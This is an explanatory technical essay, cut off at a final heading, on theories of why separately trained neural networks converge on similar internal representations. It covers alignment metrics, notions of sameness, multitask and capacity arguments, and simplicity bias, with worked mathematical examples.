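# Theoretical explanations for why learned representations should converge

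## What has to be explained, and what counts as the same representation

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next, and the last layer gives the output, such as a label for a photograph or a probability for every word that could come next in a sentence. Nobody specifies what the numbers in the hidden layers, those before the last, should represent. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what each layer computes) until the outputs are good, and the hidden layers come to represent whatever helps produce those outputs. Researchers have found since at least 2015 that separately trained networks tend to arrange the same inputs alike, even though differences in starting weights, design or training data could lead them to encode those inputs in quite unrelated ways. Several theories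 try to explain this, and they differ in their assumptions and, less visibly, in what counts as "alike".

### Representations, kernels and alignment

The part of a network up to and including one hidden layer is a function f that turns an input x into a vector f(x), with one number for each unit (artificial neuron) in that layer. The representation is this function together with the vectors it gives. In their survey of ways to compare networks, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write the vectors as a matrix R with a row for each input and a column for each unit.

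Comparing two activation matrices entry by entry makes little sense, because the order of the units is arbitrary and the two layers may have different numbers of units. The usual solution is to first compare inputs with each other within each network. The kernel of a representation is the table of dot products K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩ for every pair of inputs, so its size depends only on the number of inputs. Neuroscientists had long compared brain areas using such tables when *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to deep networks. An alignment score is any number that measures how closely two kernels agree.

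Most of the evidence below rests on one such score, the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each input i, list its k nearest neighbours in the first representation, N(i), and in the second, N′(i). The score is the average share the two lists have in common, in the form that You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, give it:

(1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

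The score runs from 0 to 1. It also works across different kinds of data, provided the inputs come in pairs. For example, one can compare a photograph's neighbours in a vision model with its caption's neighbours in a language model. If the two lists were unrelated, the expected score would be k/(n − 1), or just under 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

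*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the phenomenon. It proposes that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. Here the shadows are images and sentences, and the thing outside is the world state, written z. This is the hidden condition of the world that a photograph and its caption both depend on.

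The first measurement compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places from the Places-365 collection, with k = 10. The models were ranked by how many of 19 image-classification tasks they solved, where solving a task meant reaching at least 80% of the best result among the 78. Models that solved more tasks aligned more closely with one another, while the weak ones varied. Forty-nine of the models share one architecture and one training objective and differ in the images they learned from, some of them synthetic, so the sample is less diverse than its size suggests and varies the data much more than the design.

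The second measurement is more surprising because it compares models across modalities. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, computed the score for every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer, and kept the highest. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. As expected, vision models trained on images together with their captions scored higher still. But the scores reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that, on average, fewer than two of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also neighbours of its caption.

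That is far above chance, even allowing for the choice of the best pair of layers, but far below what identical representations would score. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is noise or real disagreement. Later work has disputed the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that network size by itself inflates similarity scores. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports scores above 0.3 with cleaner captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. So a theory has to explain both why agreement rises and why it remains incomplete. A derivation of identical representations predicts more agreement than anyone observes, so it needs a further explanation of why models fall short of it in practice.

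The choice of score also limits what we can conclude. Huh and colleagues first tried centred kernel alignment, a score from Kornblith and colleagues that compares the numerical similarities of all pairs of inputs, and saw only a very weak trend. They switched to comparing nearest neighbours, arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is a fair reason, but it means that their main result concerns which items lie close together and leaves open whether the distances agree.

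### A ladder of agreement

Two representations are never equal number for number, so any claim of convergence has to mean that they match after one of them is transformed in a permitted way. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the Platonic hypothesis does not specify which transformations are permitted, and that whether it is true depends on which ones are. The table lists the main candidates from strictest to loosest.

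| Permitted change | What it keeps | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | Each unit's responses; all distances and angles | Only the numbering |
| Reordering the units and rescaling each one separately | What each unit responds to | Distances, angles, neighbours |
| Rotation (reflections included) | Dot products, distances, angles, neighbours | The identity of single units |
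| Invertible linear map | Whatever a weighted sum of units can read out | Distances, angles, neighbours, single units |
| Invertible recoding (any one-to-one relabelling) | Which inputs receive different vectors | Everything else |

**Single units.** The first two rows are needed because a network's behaviour determines its units no more precisely than those rows allow. In a common kind of layer, each unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights going into one such unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's output unchanged. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same freedom in networks whose units raise their input to a power. Conversely, Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved a theorem, restated in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), about networks of the same architecture whose layers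 never widen from input to output. Except for certain degenerate choices of weights, if two such networks give identical outputs on a suitable set of inputs, their units match up to order and positive rescaling. Retrained networks do not give identical outputs, though, and the theorem does not cover outputs that are only approximately equal. Murphy and Brostow review early comparisons of networks trained from different random starts in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026). They report that single neurons rarely matched one to one, although whole populations of neurons spanned shared subspaces.

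A rotation is a matrix Q with QQᵀ equal to the identity. If the first representation is R and the second is RQ, the second has kernel RQQᵀRᵀ = RRᵀ, which is also the kernel of the first. The converse holds for layers of equal width, so two such representations have the same kernel exactly when they differ by a rotation. Multiplying all the vectors by a common factor changes the kernel but leaves each vector's nearest neighbours the same. Kornblith and colleagues think representations should count as the same if they differ only by a rotation and a common scaling. This is partly because, when the random starting weights are distributed equally in all directions, rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the distribution of possible training runs, but stretching them along one axis does.

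**Invertible linear maps.** A looser standard treats representations as the same if they differ only by an invertible linear map, because the next layer can undo the map. A layer with weights W that receives activations X computes some function of XW. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, leaves that product unchanged. Model stitching uses this freedom. In a 2015 study that Huh and colleagues recount, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image network to the late layers of another through a learned linear map with an added constant, and the hybrid still performed well.

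Treating representations as the same when they differ only by an invertible linear map can make a comparison on a small test set uninformative. Suppose a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, and the vectors representing those inputs are linearly independent. Then some invertible linear map carries them onto any other independent set of the same size, even random vectors. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score that ignores linear differences therefore cannot distinguish any two such representations. Tests of the Platonic hypothesis fall in this range. The language models that Herbst and colleagues examined have between 1,536 and 5,120 units in a layer, and the test set has 1,024 captions. On those data, a finding that two representations agree up to a linear map would be almost uninformative. The same claim is informative in a theorem about all possible inputs, because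 one fixed matrix must then work even for inputs that were not used to choose it.

**Invertible recoding.** Under the weakest criterion, two representations agree if they merge exactly the same inputs, that is, map them to the same vector. This is easy to satisfy. A representation that gives every photograph its own vector agrees with the raw pixels, and with any untrained network that merges nothing. Agreement up to recoding is informative only when the representations discard some distinctions between inputs, because they must then discard the same ones.

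Each notion of sameness is a special case of the next, with one exception. Reordering units is a kind of rotation, a rotation is a kind of invertible linear map, and an invertible linear map is a kind of recoding. The exception is rescaling units separately, which is a linear map but not a rotation. Two networks could therefore match neuron for neuron, apart from the scale of each neuron, and still differ in which inputs they represent as close together.

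### Why a linear match can change the neighbours

An invertible linear map can change which points are nearest neighbours, as an example with three points in a plane shows. Suppose a representation places three inputs at p = (0, 0), q = (1, 0) and r = (0, 2). The distance from p to q is 1 and from p to r is 2, so p's nearest neighbour is q. Stretching the first axis by a factor of 4 moves q to (4, 0) and leaves p and r in place, so p's nearest neighbour becomes r. Dividing the first coordinate by 4 recovers the original, so the two representations are the same up to a linear map, and anything that can be computed as a weighted sum of the coordinates in one can also be computed that way from the other. With k = 1, however, their mutual nearest-neighbour score is only 2/3, because q and r have the same nearest neighbour in both representations but p does not.

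Conversely, a perfect nearest-neighbour score does not imply that a linear map relates the two representations. If one model places three inputs on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and another places them at 0, 1 and 30, each input has the same nearest neighbour in both. The score for k = 1 is therefore perfect, but no linear map takes the first set to the second. You et al. stress that the score compares the identities of neighbours and does not require their distances to match.

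Known theorems differ in how closely they require representations to match. In the summary by Murphy and Brostow, certain contrastive methods, which train a model to tell inputs that belong together from inputs that do not, fix the representation up to a rotation, whereas models trained to predict a label or the next word fix it only up to an invertible linear map. Even if every premise of the second kind of theorem held exactly, two representations could still have a low neighbour score unless something else limited how much the linear map stretches the space.

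### Agreement with each other and agreement with the world

Huh and colleagues distinguish their Platonic hypothesis from the more modest "Anna Karenina scenario" of Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. The Platonic hypothesis adds that this common representation reflects the statistics of the reality behind the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives two definitions that draw a closely related distinction. Both apply to every setting of a model's weights that minimises the expected loss, which is the average penalty for bad outputs over the whole distribution of data, and both fix in advance a class of permitted transformations, such as rotations.

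- **Statistical identifiability:** for any two optimal settings, with representations f and f′, some permitted transformation h gives f = h∘f′.
- **Structural identifiability:** for every optimal setting, some permitted transformation h gives h∘f = u, where u(x) is the hidden variable that generated the input x.

Nelson and colleagues state both properties with a small tolerance for error and prove a version of the first for intermediate layers. The structural property implies the statistical one, because if h∘f = u and h′∘f′ = u, then f = h⁻¹∘h′∘f′, where h⁻¹∘h′ is also a permitted transformation.

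The reverse fails, and Nelson and colleagues use a regression with the wrong model to show how. Here is a bare instance:

In the data, x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and y = x². The model is a straight line, y = a + bx, fitted by least squares.

Over that interval x and x² are uncorrelated, so the best slope is 0, and the best constant is the mean of x², which is 1/3. With unlimited data, every run returns the flat line y = 1/3. The runs agree exactly, with no transformation needed, but even an invertible recoding could not recover x² from their output, because the output is the same for every x.

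The 2024 measurements compare models with each other, not with z. High alignment among vision models may reflect the world, or it may reflect the photographs, objectives and designs the models share. The cross-modal result is better evidence for the Platonic claim, because an image and its caption share little besides the scene. But people choose what to photograph and what to mention in a caption, so the common cause could instead be human attention.

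Three questions apply to any argument for convergence. What does it assume about the data, the training objective and the solution that training finds? Does it imply that representations have the same units, the same distances, the same linear readouts, or only the same distinctions? And is that agreement with another model or with the world state z?

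## The multitask argument: fewer representations serve more tasks

A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can represent photographs in many ways, but it has fewer options if it must also name breeds, judge distances and describe the weather, because a single representation has to support all of these tasks. Huh and colleagues' first explanation of convergence, the multitask scaling hypothesis, generalizes this idea. Fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for few, so models that solve more tasks should have more similar representations. Each training example adds a constraint, so more data also narrows the options. Huh and colleagues add that common training objectives already contain many tasks. For example, predicting the next word may require grammar in one sentence and geography in the next. The hypothesis would explain why they found closer agreement among vision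 models that solved more tasks.

### From fewer solutions to similar solutions

The idea has an earlier source in neuroscience, where researchers wanted to know why networks trained to recognise objects resemble the visual areas of the brain. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, proposed the contravariance principle, which says that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can solve it. Their example compares sorting photographs into a thousand categories with telling apart two simple shapes on a grey background. Almost any network can learn to separate the shapes, but far fewer can sort the photographs. Finding that some network separates the shapes as a brain does would therefore be a matter of luck.

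Cao and Yamins call task A harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. The solutions of A are then a subset of the solutions of B, so the principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions is true by definition, as they acknowledge. Ten tasks leave fewer solutions than three if the ten include the three. Otherwise, we can't conclude this, because ten easy tasks may rule out fewer solutions than one hard task.

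A smaller set of solutions does not by definition have more similar members, so the argument needs a further step to show that they converge. Cao and Yamins use "dispersion" for both the size and the variability of a set of solutions, but a set can shrink without becoming less variable. Suppose a walker can cross a mountain range by going over a low hill in the middle or around it to the left or right. If the hill becomes a cliff, the routes over it disappear, and two remaining routes picked at random will typically differ more than before because the middle of the set is gone. The typical difference between solutions can therefore grow as a set shrinks, even though the greatest difference cannot.

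In some neural networks, adding tasks never narrows the set of suitable representations to one. If a model answers every task with a weighted sum of its representation's components, changing the weights can undo any invertible linear map of the representation, however many tasks there are. So if a representation solves all the tasks, every invertible linear transform of it does too.

Cao and Yamins offer the principle as a heuristic: two systems that solve a hard task probably share whatever matters for solving it. They do not claim that any task has a unique solution. Turning the heuristic into a theorem requires specifying what the solutions share and which extra assumption makes them share it.

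### Eight world states

A small example shows what the tasks contribute. Suppose a room has a light that is on or off, a door that is open or shut, and a cat that is present or absent, so the world has eight possible states. If we ignore for now which vector a model assigns to each state and record only which states share a vector, the representation is a partition, a division of the eight states into cells. There are 4,140 possible partitions.

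Each task is to report one of the three facts. A partition lets the model report the light if no cell mixes states with the light on and states with the light off, so each cell must lie inside one of two groups of four states. Four states can be partitioned in 15 ways, so 15 × 15 = 225 partitions qualify. If the model must also report the door, each cell must lie inside one of four groups of two. Each group can stay together or split, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 partitions. If the model must report the cat as well, every state needs its own cell, which leaves one partition.

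| Facts the model must report | Adequate partitions | Cells in the least detailed one | Pairs of states it merges (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,140 | 1 | 28 |
| Light | 225 | 2 | 12 |
| Light, door | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Light, door, cat | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The count falls as the multitask hypothesis predicts, but the 225 partitions that support reading the light still vary. One model might track the light and the door, and another the light and the cat. Both can report the light, which is their only task, but they differ on whether to merge the two states in 8 of the 28 pairs.

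In every row of the table, however, exactly one adequate partition is the least detailed. For the light alone, it has two cells, "on" and "off". Two models that keep no more than they need will therefore agree completely even with this one task, although neither can tell an open door from a shut one. Minimality produces this agreement, and adding tasks makes the shared partition finer until it matches the world's eight states. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) proves the general version: for any finite family of tasks with definite answers, the coarsest state sufficient for all of them is unique up to relabelling, and enlarging the family can only refine it. For models that are not minimal, added tasks do contribute to agreement directly. The last column of the table is also the largest number of pairs on which two adequate partitions can disagree, and it falls to zero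 as tasks are added.

Even the single partition in the last row does not determine the vectors. A model could place the eight states at the corners of a cube, where each state's three nearest neighbours differ from it in one fact. It could also place them along a line in an arbitrary order. Both layouts keep all eight states distinct, and a sufficiently flexible decoder can read all three facts from either. If the order on the line is random, the expected mutual nearest-neighbour score between the two layouts for k = 3 is 3/7, which is chance for eight items. The counting argument therefore gives, at best, agreement up to an invertible recoding. Stronger agreement requires a limit on how the model reads its answers from the representation.

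### What a capable agent has to remember

The room example assumes that answers are perfect and facts are certain. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a comparable result for agents that act under uncertainty, choose partly at random and make some mistakes. Each agent sees only part of its environment. Its history is everything it has observed and done so far, and its memory is the function of that history that its choices depend on.

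Suppose a robot faces a closed box. In one history it saw someone put a ball inside, and in another it saw someone take the ball out. The robot's current view is the same in both. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a possible result, here opening the lid and seeing a ball, and the robot bets on whether the result will occur. If the result has probability p, the margin of the test is m = |p − ½|, its distance from a coin flip. The best bet succeeds with probability V* = ½ + m. If the robot's actual probability of success is V, its regret is

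δ = 1 − V/V*

that is, the share of the achievable success that it gives up. A robot that makes the wrong bet with probability w succeeds with probability V* − 2mw, so δ = 4mw/(1 + 2m). On tests close to a coin flip, wrong bets cost almost nothing. On tests with a large margin, low regret is possible only if wrong bets are rare.

Suppose the probability of seeing a ball is 0.75 after the first history and 0.25 after the second, and the robot's memory merges the two histories. The robot must then bet on the ball with the same probability q after both. It makes the wrong bet with probability 1 − q after the first and q after the second, and these add up to 1. With a margin of 0.25, always making the wrong bet gives a regret of 2/3, so the average regret over the two histories is 1/3 whatever q is. Nayebi's Theorem 5 generalises this calculation. If the tests have a margin of at least γ, the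 average regret is at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ) times the probability that the evaluation draws a merged pair together with a test on which the right bets are opposite.

Low regret thus prevents a memory from merging too much, but it does not prevent one from keeping too much. To get agreement, Nayebi's Corollary 5 adds minimality. Label each history with the right bet on every test, writing "undecided" where the margin is below γ. A memory is minimal if it merges all histories that have the same labels. Two agents then have memories that agree up to an invertible recoding, on the histories that the evaluation covers, provided that:

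- the same tests and the same pairs of histories apply to both, and the regret of each shrinks to zero;
- both memories are minimal;
- whenever two histories have different labels, some test that the evaluation actually uses calls for opposite bets on them, with a margin of at least γ.

The proof has the same two parts as the room example. Vanishing regret rules out a partition coarser than the one the labels give, and minimality rules out a finer one. Nayebi derives the first part from performance but assumes minimality.

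The agents also agree on less than a full picture of the world. If a ball is 60% likely after one history and 90% likely after another, the right even-odds bet is the same. With γ at 0.1 or less, and no other test to separate them, a minimal memory has to merge the two histories. Nayebi shows that even perfect answers to every even-odds bet can leave such probabilities undetermined. But if the agent can choose between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning, the point at which it switches to the lottery reveals the probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the mean squared error of the recovered probability is at most 1/400.

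### A world model in the agent's choices

Bets of this kind also support a result about agreement with the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that sees the full state of a finite environment whose rules don't change, and in which every state can lead to every other. For any goal made up of at most n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that one can then recover the environment's transition probabilities, the chance P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, from the agent's choices alone. The error is at most

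√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The procedure gives the agent a choice of two goals, such as making a transition happen at most k times in a series of attempts or more than k times. A capable agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. Raising k until the agent switches goals shows roughly how often the transition occurs. For P = 0.3, a flawless agent and n = 101, the error bound is about 0.065. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything useful from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes (n = 1).

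Richens and colleagues show that any two sufficiently general agents must contain approximately the same model of their environment. This looks like support for the Platonic claim, but the result locates the model in the policy, the rule that maps histories and goals to actions, and leaves open how any layer arranges the information. The procedure extracts the model from the agent's choices alone. If a hidden layer were recoded and the next layer undid the change, the hidden vectors would differ, but the choices and the extracted model would stay the same. The procedure would also extract the same model from an enormous lookup table with the right entries.

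### From many decision boundaries to a position

Distances become relevant to the argument once a model has to output its confidence. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) studies a world state z that is a point in a D-dimensional space. The model receives only a series of noisy measurements of z, with noise of size σ, scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function. Each task is to determine on which side of a straight boundary z lies, where the boundary is the set of points satisfying cᵢ·z = bᵢ. An optimal model outputs the correct probability for each task given the measurements so far.

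That probability depends on distance. Let μ be the average of the t unscrambled measurements, which is the best estimate of z. If μ lies far from a boundary, the model can be nearly certain of the side, and if μ lies on the boundary, the probability is one half. With cᵢ scaled to length 1, the optimal output for task i is

yᵢ = Φ((cᵢ·μ − bᵢ)√t / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Since Φ is invertible, each output reveals the distance from μ to one boundary. Suppose D = 2, the boundaries are the two axes, σ = 0.2, and the model has seen four measurements, so that σ/√t = 0.1. Outputs of 0.84 and 0.16 correspond to +1 and −1 on the normal scale, which puts μ at 0.1 to the right of the vertical axis and 0.1 below the horizontal one. With more boundaries than dimensions, least squares combines the distances:

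μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ(b + (σ/√t)Φ⁻¹(y))

The rows of C are the vectors cᵢ, and the formula works if they span all D dimensions, which requires at least D tasks. The model computes y from its hidden state, so the hidden state must contain μ. Networks usually produce probabilities by applying an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of hidden units. This function closely resembles Φ, so Φ⁻¹ nearly cancels it, and μ is therefore approximately a weighted sum of the hidden units.

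Noise is essential here because without it an optimal model outputs only 0 or 1, which shows which side of each boundary a point is on but not how far it is from the boundary. The tasks then divide the space into cells, as in the room with the cat.

Vafidis and colleagues tested the theory on recurrent networks, which update an internal state at each time step, and on transformers, the design behind current language models. They trained the networks only on the classifications, then fitted a linear readout of z on three quarters of a two-dimensional space and tested it on the remaining quarter. In recurrent networks, the readout explained a median of 96% of the variance in that quarter. In higher dimensions, the readout failed when there were fewer tasks than dimensions and improved once the number of tasks matched the number of dimensions. The improvement was very clear in transformers and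 more gradual in recurrent networks. A recurrent network trained without noise did not form the two-dimensional sheet of stable states that the others used to store their estimate. More noise during training made the classifications less accurate but improved the readout, which worked as well with three tasks and extra noise as with twelve tasks and no extra noise.

This is much stronger than a recoding, because any two optimal models contain the same estimate of the world state, and a linear map can read it from each. Their whole hidden layers need not match. The recurrent networks had 64 units for a two-dimensional estimate, and the theorem does not constrain the other directions. Only about a tenth of the recurrent units were active at any time, whereas the transformers showed no such sparsity. In both kinds of network, single units responded to mixtures of the two coordinates.

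How well the learned representation matches the world also depends on how Vafidis and colleagues set up the tasks. The learned coordinates are those in which the task boundaries are straight and the noise has the assumed form. The result extends to curved boundaries if they are nearly straight at the scale of the noise. For tasks such as summarising a contract, nobody knows which coordinates would meet these conditions, or how many there are. Other theorems concern recovering hidden variables without task labels.

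### Tasks that each use a few factors

Vafidis and colleagues call a representation disentangled when the hidden variables lie along perpendicular directions, regardless of which units carry them. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter definition, in which each learned unit matches one true factor, up to order and scale. Its theorem achieves this stricter form of disentanglement by limiting the readouts.

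Let u(x) be a list of m true factors behind an input x, such as an object's colour, size and position. In each task, the label depends on a weighted sum of these factors, w·u(x), and the model predicts it with a weighted sum of its own m units, ŵ·f(x). If the model fits every task perfectly, the two sums are equal for every input. Take m tasks whose true weights are linearly independent, and stack the true weights as the rows of a matrix W and the learned weights as the rows of Ŵ. Then Wu(x) = Ŵf(x). If the true factors vary in all m dimensions, both matrices are invertible, so f(x) = Lu(x), where L = Ŵ⁻¹W is a fixed invertible matrix. Varied tasks therefore determine the representation up to an invertible linear map. More tasks of the same kind cannot remove L, because the learned weights can compensate for any invertible linear change to f.

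Sparsity can remove this mixing of factors. Suppose that each task depends on only a few factors, and that the learned predictor may use no more units than the task has relevant factors. Suppose also that the factors are colour and size, and that the model has one unit for their sum and one for their difference. For a task that depends only on colour, the limit is one unit, but this model must add both units and halve the result. A model with separate units for colour and size needs only one. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that under the full set of conditions, L can only reorder and rescale the factors.

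These conditions are demanding. They require infinitely many tasks, with weights that are not concentrated on special values. For each factor, the tasks that do not use it must together cover all the others. If colour and size only ever mattered together, for example, no task would penalise a model for mixing them. Imposing the exact limit on the number of units is also intractable, so in practice Lachapelle and colleagues replaced it with a penalty on the predictors' weights.

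They tried this on 3D Shapes, a collection of simple synthetic scenes with known factors. All the methods they compared found the factors up to a linear map, except when the penalty was very strong. The penalty that favours sparse weights also matched units to single factors, even when the factors were correlated. A rival method that used an ordinary penalty and then searched for statistically independent directions did badly when the correlation was strong. Varied tasks are therefore enough to recover the factors up to a linear map, but matching single units to factors takes a special training method. Ordinary networks are not trained with such a penalty, so the theorem gives little reason to expect their units to correspond.

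### Few tasks, different tasks and surplus detail

Nayebi's theorem assumes that both agents face the same tests, but real models learn from different data, and their tasks may hardly overlap. In the room example, a minimal model that reports the light and the door merges states that differ only in the cat, while one that reports the door and the cat merges states that differ only in the light. The two models therefore differ in whether they merge 8 of the 28 pairs of states. If each learns more tasks about the same room until its tasks require every distinction, both arrive at the eight-cell partition, even if they have no task in common. Two narrow systems may never reach it. Huh and colleagues concede that a model of protein structure and a model that keeps a car in its lane might share little, and that special purposes may favour shortcuts detached from reality.

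Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested convergence across different tasks directly. Small transformers were trained to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross. The cities were identified only by number, and the models were never given their coordinates. Models trained on a single kind of question arranged the cities quite differently depending on the kind: distance gave thread-like structures, angles gave a sheet, and compass directions gave scattered clusters. When each model was trained on two or three kinds, the representations aligned more closely, even between models with no kind of question in common. Centred kernel alignment levelled off at about 0.85 out of 1 in most of the layers measured.

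Park presents this as only partial evidence for the multitask hypothesis because all the models shared one design. The counting argument also doesn't fully explain the finding. Reporting distances already requires telling the cities apart, because two cities in different places lie at different distances from most others. Further tasks therefore add few distinctions to a model trained on distances alone. The added tasks changed the layout of the vectors, which the number of partitions doesn't determine. Park leaves open why training on several tasks produces a more map-like layout.

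A shared layout can also hide differences. Park took a model trained on all seven question types and fine-tuned it on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, using one pair of question types at a time. When the pair included distance, a linear readout's errors in locating the new cities were nearly ten times as large as with other pairs. Park suspects that the model stored these cities in directions that the usual measurements miss.

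The most serious difficulty for the argument is that a representation may keep detail its tasks don't need. Success on a task shows that the representation keeps the distinctions the task needs, but not what else it keeps. Meng and colleagues compared pairs of image classifiers that performed almost equally on their original task, with an average gap of 0.0036. One classifier in each pair was trained with an extra objective that preserved additional structure, and it scored about 0.17 higher on new tasks learned from a few examples. Performing almost equally on the original task therefore did not determine what else the representations kept.

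A score for correct answers does not penalise a model for making unnecessary distinctions, and a large network has room for many of them. Cao and Yamins therefore expect comparisons with the brain to work best when a network is just large enough for its task. If the tasks stay fixed, more capacity should allow more solutions and lead to less agreement between networks. Huh and colleagues report the opposite trend, in which larger models agree more. If that trend is real, something other than the tasks must limit which solutions large networks learn.

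## Capacity and simplicity bias: which of many solutions a large network picks

Huh and colleagues explain the closer agreement among larger models partly by capacity, the range of functions a model can compute. According to their capacity hypothesis, a small model may be unable to express the best solution, so small models of different designs learn different substitutes. Larger models can express the best solution, or something close to it, so they should all converge on it.

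The earlier example of data that follow y = x², for x between −1 and 1, shows how. The best fit for a small model that can produce only straight lines is y = 1/3, and for one that can produce only multiples of |x| it is y = 0.75|x|. The root-mean-square difference between these fits is about 0.22. If both models gain an x² term, both fit the data exactly and therefore agree. Lack of capacity causes disagreement only between models with different limitations, since two models that can produce only straight lines agree perfectly, however badly they fit.

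### Two good models have similar outputs

The capacity hypothesis has four premises: an optimal solution exists, larger model classes reach it, it is unique, and different training objectives share it. Huh and colleagues also assume that there is enough data and that training can find the optimum. An optimal input-output function often exists and is unique. With squared error, for example, the best prediction for an input x is the average of y given x, and any function that differs from it on inputs that occur has a higher error. The premise about objectives is more doubtful. A model that labels photographs and a model that fills in their missing patches produce different kinds of output, so no single function is optimal for both. They could share an optimum only in their hidden layers, where uniqueness is much harder to defend.

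If all four premises hold, a short calculation shows how much agreement follows. Let g* be the optimal function from inputs to outputs, and let d be a distance between functions, such as the root-mean-square difference between their outputs. If g₁ and g₂ each lie within ε of g*, the triangle inequality gives

d(g₁, g₂) ≤ d(g₁, g*) + d(g*, g₂) ≤ 2ε

With squared error, a model's expected loss exceeds the minimum by exactly d(g, g*)², the square of its distance from the optimal function. A model with an excess loss of 0.01 is therefore 0.1 from the optimum, and two such models are at most 0.2 apart. Similarly, two classifiers that each mislabel 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10% of them. If there were two optimal functions a distance D apart, the bound for two models each within ε of an optimum would be 2ε + D, which does not shrink to zero as the models improve.

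This bound applies to outputs, whereas alignment scores compare hidden layers. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models with the same mapping on the training data can have different internal representations. Elsewhere they cite a 2018 analysis by Balestriero and Baraniuk as showing that models with similar outputs have similar internal activations. That cannot be true of every setting of the weights, because it is easy to change a hidden layer without changing the outputs.

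Extra width makes such changes easier. One can duplicate a hidden unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a unit that responds to any feature of the input and set its outgoing weights to zero. Both steps change the kernel without changing the output. In a linear network, one can also multiply a hidden layer's activations by any invertible matrix and undo this in the next layer. For a layer of h units whose activations vary in all h directions, that matrix has h² free parameters. Rotations, which preserve the kernel, account for h(h − 1)/2 of them. The other h(h + 1)/2 change the kernel, which is 3 parameters for a layer of two units and 500,500 for a layer of a thousand.

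Greater capacity therefore brings networks' outputs closer to a common optimum, but it also increases the number of different hidden representations that could produce those outputs. The capacity hypothesis can explain why representations agree only if training selects similar ones from this growing set.

### Three things called simplicity

Huh and colleagues propose the simplicity bias hypothesis to explain that selection. It states that deep networks are biased towards simple fits to the data, and that the bias grows stronger in larger models. A network with a billion weights could learn a needlessly complicated solution, but training would steer it towards the simplest one. Part of the bias may come from explicit measures such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Huh and colleagues also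 cite evidence of a bias without any such measures.

"Simple" has at least three meanings in this argument. A function is simple if it has a short description, and the standard measure of this is its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. K depends only on the function's inputs and outputs. The weights can also be small, meaning that the sum of their squares is small. The representation can be small too, meaning a small sum of squared hidden activations over the training inputs plus the squared readout weights, which turn those activations into outputs. Multiplying all hidden activations by ten and dividing the readout weights by ten leaves the function, and therefore K, unchanged, but changes both sums.

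A recent theorem connects simple functions with small weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step δ. Let θ be the list of all weights, and take the network with the smallest sum of squares among those that compute a function f. For that network,

‖θ‖²/δ² ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

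where the symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If the shortest program has a million bits, the right-hand side is about 50,000. The logarithm appears because most of the information lies in which weights differ from zero, and specifying one position in a large network takes a logarithmic number of bits.

So among perfect fits of this kind, a network with the smallest weights also has a nearly minimal description. The theorem covers only the global minimum and does not show that training reaches it. It fixes how small the weights can be but does not imply that only one network attains that minimum. Musat's preliminary results for independently drawn random weights showed no comparable preference for short programs.

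### Evidence for a bias towards simple functions

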